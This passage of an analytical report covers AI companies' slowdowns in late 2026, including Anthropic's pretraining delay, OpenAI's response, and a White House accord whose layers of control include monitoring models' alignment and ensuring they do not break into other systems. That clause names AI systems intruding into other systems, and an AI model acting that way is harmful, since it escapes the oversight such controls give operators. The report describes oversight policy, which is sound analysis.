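Commercial and political motives make the statements hard to interpret. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A leading company gains if a slowdown preserves its position. Members of Congress were also demanding action, and Berkowitz suggests that companies may have wanted to avoid restrictions set by others. On the other hand, AI share prices fell that week, and Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because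 it had too much safety work to do. These were real setbacks, though much smaller than falling behind would be.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their statements would look like an attempt to get favourable regulation or influence the election.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

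On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He said no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted better protection against theft and better alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to safety projects, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The models it was already selling stayed available.

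A second measure is the experimental waiting period mentioned earlier. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks a very substantial delay. He writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. As a rough estimate from the earlier formulas, if a leader with a six-month lead stopped completely for six weeks, a follower that got 80 percent of its initial progress from copying would close about a fifth of the gap. An equally strong rival one month behind would overtake the leader. Anthropic probably loses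 less ground than this, because it can keep improving existing models and preparing the next one while pretraining is paused.

The safety benefit is equally uncertain. At the rate of learning in Gan's calibration, six weeks of ordinary safety research would cut the hazard at later capability levels by about 11 percent. Moving all capability research into safety would increase the reduction to about 23 percent. Anthropic moved only some of its staff, so on these assumptions the benefit would fall between the two. Better security could add to the benefit by making the next model harder to steal, but Gan's figures for safety learning don't include this effect.

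OpenAI responded the same day but did not announce a delay of its own. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. They also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Because they proposed shared standards, their response is consistent with both Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that a company may slow down if its rival does and Gan's prediction that it will mostly carry on. Rivals also had little time to react, because Amodei disclosed the delay on the last day of the month in which pretraining had been due to start.

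None of these episodes comes close to the 12-month pause in Gan's calibration. OpenAI's first pause covered only part of its work, and Anthropic's delay had not ended by early December. Outsiders cannot compare the companies' best internal models before and after each delay, or know how fast the companies would have advanced without it. A company with a strong unreleased model can also postpone the next one with less risk to its competitive position.

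The cases provide little evidence for the replacement argument either. When OpenAI paused, its closest competitors included Anthropic, which the Future of Life Institute rates as more careful. Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic was beating OpenAI, but he did not attribute this to the pause. When Anthropic delayed a model two months later, OpenAI was one of the rivals that could have benefited. So far, the developers that may have benefited include some with fairly good safety ratings. That would be less likely if a pause applied to every leading American company.

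Amodei still opposes a general halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also accepts that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. The extra year or two he wants is longer than most of the leads he describes. A delay of that length would use up the whole lead unless Chinese developers slowed too, either by agreement or because they had less to copy.

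### What governments have done

The American government has so far asked companies to be safer without asking them to be slower. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

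- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force and sets no limit on speed. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that some measures might later become law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed the accord but called it only a start, while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

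In terms of the race models, the accord could reduce each company's hazard at a given speed, but companies might use some of the added safety to go faster, as they do in Gan's contest. It also does little to help rivals trust each other, because the auditors report to a company's own board and would not tell competitors whether the company had slowed down. Amodei considers giving evaluators employee-level access the key step towards verifying any agreement on pace, and notes that the accord recommends similar measures.

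US officials have rejected a national slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States cannot pause because China will not, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". Later that month, Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes" and that it was leading China by a lot. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). On the day Trump and AI CEOs signed the voluntary accord, he also supported rapidly expanding data centres and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

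The model of Roussel and colleagues predicts that even with a large lead, the United States would pause only if it feared catastrophe enough, and Condon reports that Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown. Bessent's reason for not pausing is instead a prediction about how China would react, which is untested because the United States has not slowed its own developers.

China has agreed to cooperate on AI safety but has not agreed to slow down. At a meeting in September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep the technology safe. Amodei says the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Information about accidents could change how much each government fears a catastrophe, which matters in these models, but it does not limit either side's progress. Berkowitz saw no sign in China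 of the alarm that had led American executives to call for restraint.

Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement with authoritarian governments is a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks an agreement to test models before release would be harder to reach, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, much as Cold War treaties capped the number of missiles but preserved each country's deterrent. But secret training runs, which Anthropic warned about in June, would make a speed limit harder to verify.
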